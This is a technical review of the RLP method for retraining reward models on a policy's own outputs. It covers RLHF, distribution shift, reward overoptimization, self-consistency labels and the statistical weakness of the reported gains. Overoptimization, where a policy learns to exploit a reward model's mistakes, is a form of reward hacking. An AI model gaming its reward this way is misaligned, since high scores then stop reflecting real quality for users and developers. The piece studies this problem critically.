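# Reward Learning on Policy: retraining a reward model on its policy's own outputs (Lang, Huang and Li, NAACL 2024)

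## Why would a reward model lose accuracy as the language model it trains changes?

Lang, Huang and Li proposed reward learning on policy (RLP), a method for training language models on human preferences, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (NAACL 2024). Preference training ordinarily uses a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. RLP retrains the reward model on the language model's own outputs, without new human labels.

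### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLP modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on instructions paired with example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. We can treat the language model as a policy, a rule π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to an instruction x.

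The developers then use the SFT model to sample two responses to each of many instructions, and ask people which response they prefer. Each judgment produces a pair of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, called a preference pair.

A reward model learns from these pairs. Usually it starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

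−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that someone prefers one response depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. All the pairs came from the SFT model, so the loss tests the scores only on the kind of text that the SFT model writes. Any score for a different kind of text is an extrapolation.

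In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy against the reward model, which stays fixed. Lang and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability toward those that score better than expected. The quantity to maximize is the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is zero when the policy and the SFT model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty.

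### The paper's two claims

Lang and colleagues claim that a fixed reward model becomes inaccurate as PPO changes what the policy writes. The reward model soon has to score responses unlike those it learned from, a mismatch called distribution shift. They also claim that PPO pushes the policy toward the reward model's mistakes, because it raises the probability of whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

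*Reward Learning on Policy* cites earlier work for the loss of accuracy and does not measure it before and after PPO. It illustrates the shift with one example, the length of responses, stating that the average output grows from 278 characters after SFT to 637 tokens after PPO. A token is a fragment of a word, roughly four characters in English, so this would be a ninefold increase. The true increase is about 2.3-fold, because both figures are in characters. They come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with commercial language models. Its main text mixes the units in the same way, but a table in its appendix gives both lengths in characters, 277.5 for the SFT model and 637.7 after 20 steps of PPO on simulated preferences. An average of 637 tokens was also impossible because Dubois and colleagues capped these outputs at 300 tokens.

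Even with the units corrected, the example shows only that a shift occurred. Human annotators in the AlpacaFarm study preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, so people presumably wanted some of the added length. Length also did not rise steadily. In the runs on human preferences, the average fell from 683 characters after 40 PPO steps to 624 after 80 and 496 after 200.

### Where the claims come from

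Concern about distribution shift is about as old as RLHF for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and warned that a reward model would face a large shift if the policy moved far from its starting point. They therefore collected labels during training, fitting the reward model once before PPO began and refitting it 19 more times, each time adding labels on the current policy's outputs. They compared this policy with one whose reward model had seen only the original model's outputs, using 60,000 labels in each case. According to the results table, human judges preferred the summaries from the policy trained with fresh labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The introduction gives 71% for Reddit, without explaining the difference. On an easier task, continuing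 a story in a cheerful or vivid style, fresh labels made no difference. The need for them therefore seems to depend on the task, though the summarization result comes from few training runs.

Overoptimization got its standard measurement from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels in the necessary quantity would have cost too much, so a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers trained policies against the small models and watched the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning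 followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with constants α and β fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a later and higher peak. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance. It worked like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

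Gao and colleagues' analysis also explains how a reward model's score can overstate improvement without true quality declining. Suppose that the score equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, so true quality improves less than the score predicts, but it never declines. They expect that declines come mainly from responses outside the training distribution. They also use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curve, which they did not test separately.

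Dubois and colleagues found that policies trained with real human labels improved for a while and then got worse, as Gao's curve predicts. The same happened with labels from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, which the researchers flipped at random a quarter of the time. When a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels, the decline did not appear within the range they tested. Optimization moved the outputs away from the SFT model's in all three cases, so the shift alone was not enough to cause the decline. Noisy labels make the reward model worse, which leaves more errors for PPO to exploit.

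Lang and colleagues support the claim that reward models lose accuracy by citing *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's open chat models. Meta collected preferences in weekly batches, over 1.4 million comparisons in all, and gathered new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning. Touvron and colleagues explain that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new distribution of outputs. They wrote from experience of training several generations of models, but the passage cites an earlier paper for the effect and gives no figure for its size. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) did measure accuracy under distribution shift and found that it fell. It also found that reward models were overconfident on responses moderately far from their training data, but well calibrated on responses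 very far from it. A policy partway through PPO plausibly produces moderately unfamiliar text.

### The price of fresh labels

Lang and colleagues accept that newer data would fix the problem of stale training data, but they object that collecting it is difficult. They draw on the experience of Ziegler and colleagues, who had tried it. Interleaving labeling, reward modeling and PPO made the software far more complicated, and a bug in any part stopped the whole run. It was also hard to adjust one component while the others were changing. Quality control suffered because some of a careless worker's answers had already gone into the reward model by the time the labeling company identified that worker. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended labeling a batch, training the policy to completion, and then labeling another batch from the new policy. Meta's weekly schedule resembles this.

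Collecting labels in batches removes most of the engineering trouble, but the labels still cost money. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for labels on 10,000 instructions, or 30 cents each. At that rate, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $425,000, and probably more because they covered longer, multi-turn conversations. An academic group can afford one batch at AlpacaFarm's scale, but would find it much harder to pay for a new batch for every version of every experiment.

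### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Would a large enough first batch make the later ones unnecessary? Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it generally would not. Call the SFT model π₁ and the policy after some training πᵢ. Let θ° be the reward model parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from π₁, and θ* those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from πᵢ. As the number of labeled SFT pairs grows, the fitted reward model approaches the performance of θ°. PPO, however, is now scoring responses from πᵢ, and on those, by the definition of θ*,

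Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

where Lᵢ is the expected loss on pairs from πᵢ. The two sides are sure to be equal only while the policy is still the SFT model. After that, more SFT data brings the reward model closer to the wrong target, and the policy updates computed from it generally inherit the error.

The argument assumes, as Ackermann and colleagues state, that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Fitting a straight line to a curve shows why this matters. The best line for the left half of the curve differs from the best line for the right half, and more data from the left half won't change that. If the curve were a straight line, enough data from either half would determine the whole line. Similarly, a reward model able to represent human preferences exactly could be optimal for every policy at once. Unlimited SFT data would be enough to find it, because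 a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

The assumption is reasonable, because one number per response from a network of limited size is a crude summary of many people's judgments. The inequality doesn't specify the size of the gap, which could be trivial for a large reward model and serious for a small one. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy problem in which a "response" is a point in a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model has four hidden units. On pairs drawn from the current policy, the reward model's rankings agreed well with the true ones at first but quickly got worse as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then declined. They observed both claimed effects directly, but the design guaranteed the misfit, because four hidden units cannot fit a bumpy surface.

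Real datasets are finite, and that brings a further limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model the possible responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards, and someone chooses the pairs to compare without any knowledge of those rewards. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

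√min{log M, K}

Once K passes log M, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the upper limit on the gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

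The ceiling holds however one fits the reward model, so within this theory, retraining on the same labels cannot raise it. Two assumptions limit this conclusion. The theory assumes that the starting policy has no information about which answers are good, whereas a pretrained language model has some. It also excludes comparisons between outputs of an already improved policy, because that policy reflects earlier labels. Separately, the theory's KL values do not carry over to PPO, which Gao and colleagues observed uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples.

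The fullest test of refreshed labels under PPO is by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labeled the pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the labels and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and one with four.

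With a single round, the gold score collapsed, turning negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, the score no longer collapsed in any variant that restarted the policy from the SFT model, however the researchers combined the preference data. Pooling the preference pairs from all rounds gave the best results, with the clearest advantage at KL values between 50 and 200.

Pooling also quadruples the amount of data, so its success does not isolate the effect of freshness. A weaker variant is more informative here. It discarded all earlier pairs and trained each reward model only on the newest batch, which was the same size as the first. That variant avoided the collapse too. With quantity held constant, labels on the policy's recent outputs made the reward model harder to exploit, which is what the distribution-shift account predicts. (This was the configuration with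 four seeds.)

Where the policy started each round mattered as much as the data. When PPO continued from the previous round's policy, early damage persisted, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point improved results steadily but did not catch up with a full restart. At 70 million parameters, averaging or combining the reward models from different rounds did not beat using the latest one. At 160 million, some combinations came close to the pooled-data result.

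Later rounds brought less benefit, and for most methods the gains leveled off after the third. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. If k rounds divide a total distance d equally and the constants of their formula stay the same, refreshing the reward model adds β·d·log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four. The prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds, but they don't when each round restarts from the SFT model, so the agreement is only qualitative.

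Some overoptimization remained after all four rounds in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full spread of scores from the reward model and the gold model, and in each round the two diverged again once the policy had moved far enough. The models were very small and the judge was simulated, so the size of the effects may not transfer to larger models. Like their best configuration, RLP restarts the policy from the SFT model and keeps the original preference pairs, but it has no equivalent of the gold model's new labels.

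## How does RLP retrain the reward model without new human labels?

RLP retrains the reward model using information that a program can compute from the policy's own responses, so it needs no new human labels. Lang and colleagues propose two methods. One changes how the reward model represents those responses, and the other builds artificial preference pairs from them. Both fit into the same five-step procedure.

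### The five steps

1. Collect a set D of human preference pairs on responses from the SFT model.
2. Train a reward model r on D.
3. Starting from the SFT model, train a policy π with PPO against r, using a set U of instructions without labels.
4. Sample responses from π to the instructions in U, and train a new reward model r′ on D together with these policy samples.
5. Starting from the SFT model again, train a second policy π′ with PPO against r′.

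Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary RLHF. In the experiments, D covers 10,000 instructions and U contains 20,000. Sampling ten responses for each instruction in U gives step 4 about 200,000 unlabeled responses.

RLP retrains the reward model and the policy only once each, although Lang and colleagues describe them as training each other iteratively. The second policy, π′, starts from the SFT model, which Wolf and colleagues later found much safer than continuing from the previous policy, π. But restarting also means that the retrained reward model, r′, learns from the responses of π and then has to score those of π′, which does not exist when r′ is trained.

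Early in step 5, π′ produces text like the SFT model's, which the human pairs cover. If it then moves toward the kind of text that π produced, the policy samples cover that too. But r′ scores text differently from r by design, so PPO may move π′ toward text that neither set covers. In one example in the paper, about how to divide clothes among drawers, the PPO policy answers in one long sentence, while both RLP policies give bulleted lists. A single example doesn't establish how far the policies differ in general. Still, the claim that RLP keeps the reward model "on-distribution" is exact only for the first policy, π, and approximate for the final policy, π′.

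The loss for r′ in step 4 is

L_R + λ · L_M

where L_R is the ordinary preference loss, averaged over D and a set D̂ of artificial pairs, L_M is a "multi-view" loss on the policy samples, and λ sets its weight. RLP-UML, short for unsupervised multi-view learning, drops D̂ and sets λ to 0.5. RLP-SPG, short for synthetic preference generation, keeps D̂ and sets λ to zero. Lang and colleagues split the method in two to save computation, and they report no results for the full loss.

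### RLP-UML: two responses as two views

RLP-UML takes two of the policy's responses to an instruction, treats them as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model to represent them similarly. The loss comes from *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020), which mainly concerns images.

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when the two are independent, and one bit when A reveals the result of a fair coin toss B. The information bottleneck is a training goal that uses this measure. A representation z of an input v should keep its information about the label t that a model has to predict, and lose everything else. The information in z splits into two parts,

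I(v; z) = I(t; z) + I(v; z | t)

where the bar means "given". The second part is what z retains about the input beyond anything relevant to the label, so it is superfluous. Separating the two parts directly requires labels.

Federici and colleagues found a way around this when each item comes in two views. Take two photographs of one object from different angles, where the label is the kind of object. Both photographs reveal the label, so anything that only one of them reveals, such as the camera angle, is safe to discard. The guarantee depends on a condition called mutual redundancy:

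I(t; v₁ | v₂) = 0 and I(t; v₂ | v₁) = 0

Given either view, the other adds no information about the label. Federici and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a representation of one view predicts the label as well as both views together if it keeps all the information the two views share.

In RLP-UML each view is the instruction plus one response. Two small networks read the reward model's final layer and output the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution p(z|v), from which the representation z comes. The loss is

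L_M = −I(z₁; z₂) + D_SKL(p(z|v₁) ‖ p(z|v₂))

where D_SKL is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. Minimizing the first term makes the two representations informative about each other. The second term penalizes any difference between their distributions. If both have a variance of 1 in every dimension, for instance, D_SKL is half the squared distance between their means.

Two responses to the same instruction can fail the redundancy condition. Suppose the instruction asks for the capital of Australia, and one response says Canberra and the other Sydney. A reward model has to predict how good each response is, but someone who has read only the Sydney response knows little about the quality of the other one.

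The one thing that two responses are certain to share is the instruction, which is not enough to rank them. Write the score as

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(x, y)

where a depends on the instruction alone. The preference loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same instruction, so a(x) cancels. All that remains is b, which reflects differences between responses, and the multi-view loss treats such differences as superfluous.

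*Out-of-Domain Intent Detection Considering Multi-Turn Dialogue Contexts* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, used this loss to train a classifier to recognize a user's intent from a dialogue. It computed both views from the same dialogue, one by averaging its word vectors and the other by weighting them. These views fit the loss better than RLP-UML's do, because a dialogue has one intent and so both views had the same label. RLP-UML applies the loss to two different texts, which can differ in quality.

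This objection comes from comparing definitions, not from an experiment, and several things weaken it in practice. The human preference loss remains in training and penalizes a reward model that can no longer tell good answers from bad. The two small networks are also on a separate branch from the layer that outputs the score, so they can drop information about quality while the layer beneath them keeps it. Some differences between responses are superficial, such as the order of two equivalent sentences, and a reward model that ignored them would probably generalize better. However, the human pairs all come from the SFT model, so no label counteracts the multi-view loss on the policy's own samples, where RLP is meant to help.

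### RLP-SPG: preference pairs from agreement

RLP-SPG assumes nearly the opposite about the same samples, namely that the differences between them show which response is better. It relies on self-consistency, the observation that when a model answers a question many times, its most common answer is often right. There are many ways to be wrong, so independent mistakes rarely produce the same answer.

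Free-text responses seldom match word for word, so RLP-SPG groups them by meaning. It uses an algorithm from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), in which a small language model, DeBERTa-large, classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two responses belong to the same cluster only if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do.

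The confidence score for an instruction is the share of its ten samples that fall in the largest cluster. If the score is at least 0.5, RLP-SPG creates a preference pair. The preferred response is the one in the largest cluster that the old reward model r scores highest, and the rejected response is a random one from the other clusters.

Suppose ten responses to an instruction fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The confidence is 0.6, so RLP-SPG keeps the instruction. The preferred response is the top scorer among the six, and the rejected one is any of the other four. If r′ gives them 1.2 and 0.9, the loss on this pair is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55, and training widens the gap. If the largest cluster had only 3 members, the confidence would be 0.3 and RLP-SPG would skip the instruction. If all ten responses fell in one cluster, the confidence would be 1.0, but there would be no response to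 reject, so the instruction would yield no pair either.

Such a label reflects both agreement among the samples and the old reward model's scores. In the example, the pair contradicts r only if the sample drawn at random from outside the largest cluster outscores all six of the cluster's members. If the scores were unrelated to the clusters, that would happen one time in seven, so most pairs would repeat a ranking that r already gives. Training on those pairs would make r′ more confident without correcting it.

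Choosing the top-scoring response may also carry over the old reward model's bias toward longer responses. In the synthetic pairs, preferred responses average 510 characters and rejected ones 449. Lang and colleagues present the preferred response in their example as more comprehensive, but they do not test whether length alone explains which responses score highest.

Agreement among samples can add information that r lacks, because a language model learns many facts in pretraining and its samples may agree on one that 10,000 preference pairs didn't cover. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods for reasoning models, describes consensus labels as offering "no independent guarantee of correctness".

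### Which instructions pass the filter?

Lang and colleagues list eight instructions with their confidence scores, four below the threshold and four above it:

| Instruction | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Describe the life and reign of Charles II | 0.1 |
| Suggest a fruit for a fruit salad | 0.2 |
| Write a short biography of a famous scientist | 0.2 |
| Describe your day in five words | 0.4 |
| Explain why the sky is blue | 0.6 |
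| Find synonyms for "tenacious" | 0.7 |
| Find the main idea of a given passage | 0.8 |
| Summarize a given news article in a tweet | 0.9 |

Lang, Huang and Li observe that the filter tends to reject open-ended instructions, especially subjective and creative ones. The life of Charles II is a factual topic, though, and its score of 0.1 means that all ten responses landed in separate clusters, presumably because each selected different facts. Two-way entailment is a strict test for long answers. If one response contains everything in another plus one more correct fact, it entails the shorter response but not vice versa, so the two land in separate clusters. The fuller answer can then end up as the rejected one.

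Kuhn and colleagues designed the algorithm for short answers to factual questions. They checked 300 answers by hand and found the clustering judgments 93% to 96% accurate, depending on the dataset. They cautioned that tasks like summarization would probably need better ways to recognize paraphrases. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples of the difficulty. In one, two accurate descriptions of what happens to heated ice fail the test because they give the information in a different order.

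Responses to chatbot instructions vary far more than answers to trivia questions. Kuhn and colleagues found that, on the harder of their two datasets, ten answers formed about two clusters when the model was right and four when it was wrong. Ackermann and colleagues applied the same kind of clustering to 20 responses per instruction from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after PPO, and found an average of about 12 clusters across 256 AlpacaFarm instructions. If 20 responses form 12 clusters, the largest can hold at most 9, less than half. A typical instruction would therefore fail RLP-SPG's threshold, at least for that model. Lang and colleagues do not report what share of their 20,000 instructions passed.

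The high score for the tweet is odd, since summaries of one article can differ a great deal. The algorithm may explain it. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer before comparing the answers. If RLP-SPG does the same, both texts contain the whole article, which entails any accurate summary of it. Two tweets about different parts of the story could then count as equivalent.

Because of the filter, the synthetic pairs come mostly from instructions with a narrow range of acceptable answers. For biographies, advice and creative writing, r′ learns only from the original human pairs. RLP-UML avoids this limitation because it uses samples from every instruction.

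### Is the commonest answer the best one?

Math problems allow a clean test because a program can check both whether answers agree and whether they are correct. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built pairs much as RLP-SPG does, preferring the most common final answer to the least common one. At first, they kept only problems on which at least half of the samples agreed. They then trained the policy directly on these pairs, without a reward model. After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 41% to 64%, about the same as when the pairs were built from the correct answers. As the model became more consistent, responses to reject were harder to find, so they sampled extra ones at a setting that produces more varied text.

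Continued training on majority answers is risky. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues saw this kind of failure in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), where they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for matching the majority of its own 32 answers to each problem. On a large set of competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when they rewarded true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. By the end, the model gave almost the same final answer to every problem.

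Shafayat and colleagues also found two ways to prevent the collapse. One was to compute the majority answers once, from a fixed model, instead of updating them as the policy changed. The other was to keep only the third of problems with the strongest majorities, which worked even over three passes through the data. RLP-SPG also computes its labels once and filters by agreement, and it mixes the synthetic pairs with human ones, so a runaway collapse seems unlikely.

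The fixed model of Shafayat and colleagues had not yet gone through their reinforcement learning, whereas RLP's samples come from a policy that PPO has already trained against the flawed reward model r. If r overrates a false claim, PPO makes that claim more common. The claim may then form the largest cluster, in which case step 4 would label it as preferred and RLP-SPG would reinforce the error that retraining was meant to remove.

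How useful agreement is also depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several Qwen and Llama models on majority-vote rewards. Only a Qwen model with extra pretraining in mathematics made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. A general-purpose Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science problems at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model benefited in mathematics, but only after fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Agreement seems useful mainly when the model is already competent in the subject. Lang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a general model from early 2023, on instructions of every kind, which is not a promising setup for learning from agreement.

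The assumption that the most common response is the best also suits mathematics better than general instructions, because the best answer to a math problem is the correct one. When an instruction has many acceptable responses, people may prefer a less common one. Lang and colleagues checked their synthetic labels on general instructions, and AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator agreed with 59% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

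## What did the authors' experiments show?

Both variants of RLP scored higher than PPO on every test that Lang and colleagues ran. The margins are small, though, and chance or longer answers could account for much of them.

### The tests

Every policy and reward model in the experiments is a version of LLaMA-7B. The training data follow AlpacaFarm's split, with 10,000 instructions with example answers for the SFT model, 10,000 for preference pairs, and 20,000 without labels. Reward modeling and PPO use AlpacaFarm's default settings.

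The main measure is the win rate, the share of instructions on which a judge prefers a model's response to one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of roughly similar ability. The test instructions include 805 from AlpacaFarm, drawn from five public sources; 80 from Vicuna, a set of questions covering different skills; and 100 from LLMBar. Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) to test judges. Each of its instructions therefore comes with one response that follows it and one that does not, but Lang and colleagues needed only the instructions.

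The usual judge is AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 simulated annotators, without the random label flips added during training. Five of the annotators use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use text-davinci-003. Dubois and colleagues found that the pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, and human annotators cost $300.

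The AlpacaFarm results also include evaluations by human judges. Lang and colleagues trained one set of models on simulated preferences for the simulated judge to evaluate and a separate set on human preferences for the human judges, so a gain under both kinds of judge is a partial replication.

| Model | AlpacaFarm, simulated | AlpacaFarm, human | LLMBar | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.7 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 50.0 |
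| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| RLP-UML | 49.1 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| RLP-SPG | 50.2 | 57.4 | 50.5 | 62.5 |

All figures are win rates in percent. RLP-SPG has the highest win rate in every column. On AlpacaFarm, its win rate is 3.4 points higher than PPO's with simulated preferences and 2.3 points higher with human ones. PPO's win rate is about 10 points higher than the SFT model's in both cases.

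Lang and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. PPO scored 36.9%, RLP-UML 37.6% and RLP-SPG 37.3%. With about 14,000 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

### Could chance explain the gains?

*Reward Learning on Policy* gives no error bars and no repeated training runs. We can work out part of the missing uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model wins a share p of n instructions, the standard error of its win rate is

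√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points for 805 instructions, 5 points for 100 and 5.6 points for 80. Dubois and colleagues reported errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points for most of their AlpacaFarm win rates. Lang and colleagues copied the win rates but left out the errors.

A difference between two models has its own standard error,

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

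where ρ is the correlation between their results on the same instructions. With no correlation, the error on AlpacaFarm is 2.5 points, and a difference must reach 4.9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Shared instructions normally produce some correlation, because both models find the same ones hard. After comparing many thousands of pairs of models, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb: the error of a difference is about the same as that of a single score. This corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and lowers the threshold to about 3.5 points. RLP-SPG's simulated gain of 3.4 points falls just short of it, and the other three gains on AlpacaFarm are well below.

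Even that threshold may be too lenient. Wang's main examples are coding and mathematics tests, which are graded consistently. AlpacaFarm's simulated judge is inconsistent, and a single verdict differed from the majority of three others 26% of the time. Testing models on the same instructions does not reduce this randomness.

On the smaller tests, RLP-SPG led PPO by only a few instructions, and the leads could be due to chance. RLP-SPG won 50 of the 80 Vicuna questions and PPO won 46. On LLMBar, the scores match 50 and 47 wins out of 99, so one verdict was probably missing. Vicuna's lead of four would be most convincing if the two models' verdicts differed on only four questions, all in RLP-SPG's favor. Even then, if each of those questions were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor RLP-SPG one time in 16. For LLMBar's lead of three, the chance is one in eight.

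These calculations don't account for variation between training runs. Two PPO runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies of different quality.

The consistency of the results is some evidence for the method. RLP-SPG also beat PPO on each of the four AlpacaFarm subsets that Lang and colleagues plot separately. But these comparisons reuse the same trained models, so one lucky training run would raise all of the scores. The tests also overlap, since AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions include the 80 Vicuna questions, and Zeng and colleagues drew part of their LLMBar subset from AlpacaFarm's preference data before filtering and editing it.

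### A borrowed baseline

Lang and colleagues took the PPO scores on AlpacaFarm, both simulated and human, from Dubois and colleagues' paper. This matters most for the human scores. Dubois and colleagues hired 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, while Lang and colleagues do not describe their judges, who may have been different people with different standards. A slightly more lenient panel could by itself produce a gain of 2.3 points. The commercial models behind the simulated judge may also have changed between the two evaluations. RLP needs a PPO policy in step 3 anyway, and scoring that policy alongside the retrained ones would have removed both doubts.

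Lang and colleagues skipped human judging on LLMBar and Vicuna because simulated and human rankings agree on AlpacaFarm. The rank correlation there is 0.98, but it covers systems with simulated win rates from 11% to 79%, so it is weak evidence that the rankings agree when systems are only two or three points apart. For example, the simulated annotators preferred an SFT model trained on 52,000 examples to one trained on 10,000, by 39.2% to 36.7%, but people preferred the model trained on less data, by 44.3% to 40.7%.

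### Which parts of the method matter?

RLP-UML had a simulated win rate of 49.1% on AlpacaFarm with the full multi-view loss, higher than with any of the three alternatives Lang and colleagues tried. A contrastive loss, which pulls together representations of responses to the same instruction and pushes others apart, reached 48.2%. MVI, which keeps the multi-view loss's term for shared information but drops its penalty on differences, reached 48.1%. InfoMax, which makes each representation keep as much information as possible about its own response, reached 44.4%, lower than ordinary PPO.

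The paper presents its method's lead over InfoMax and MVI as validation that the loss removes superficial information. The comparison with MVI isolates the term meant to do this, and the gain is one point, or about eight of 805 instructions. The 4.7-point gain over InfoMax is harder to attribute to chance, but InfoMax differs from the full loss in both terms.

The experiments on synthetic pairs are more informative because the authors reported both the accuracy of the labels and the resulting win rate. They counted a label as correct if it matched the simulated annotator's preference.

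| Source of the synthetic labels | Label accuracy (%) | AlpacaFarm win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judges two of its own responses (RLAIF) | 52 | 46.0 |
| Old reward model ranks two responses | 56 | 48.9 |
| RLP-SPG without the confidence filter | 55 | 48.7 |
| RLP-SPG | 59 | 50.2 |

RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In this version the judge was the 7-billion-parameter policy itself, which did hardly better than guessing.

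The simplest successful method takes two responses from the policy and labels the one that the old reward model scores higher as preferred. It uses no clusters or confidence scores, yet it accounts for 2.1 of the 3.4 points that RLP-SPG gained over PPO. The labels are the old reward model's own rankings, so they cannot correct those rankings. Training on them might still help because they cover 20,000 more instructions and the policy's style of text, but the 2.1 points might also be noise.

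Lang and colleagues conclude that sampling a set of responses gives better preference data than sampling a pair. Their table supports this only when the confidence filter is on. Without it, the set-based method was slightly worse than letting the old reward model rank a pair. The filter raised accuracy from 55% to 59%, but it kept only the instructions on which the policy's answers mostly agree, and the old reward model may be more accurate on those too. Lang and colleagues do not report its accuracy on them, so it is unclear how much clustering contributes.

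The 59% for RLP-SPG's labels can be compared with the human agreement rate of 66% in AlpacaFarm, although that rate measures agreement with a human majority on different pairs. The simulated annotator's inconsistency also limits the achievable score. If a single verdict departs from the majority 26% of the time, even the majority's label would match it only 74% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so RLP-SPG's labels are a little over a third of the way from guessing to that limit.

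Both sets of experiments lack a control in which Lang and colleagues retrained the reward model on the original human pairs alone and ran PPO again. Any gain in that control would have come from the second run, not from the policy samples.

### Did longer answers win?

In RLP-SPG's synthetic pairs, the preferred responses are about 14% longer on average than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to score longer responses higher, and PPO would then lengthen the policy's answers. Lang and colleagues say that RLP-SPG produces longer and more comprehensive answers than RLP-UML, and they give one example, but they do not report average lengths for either policy.

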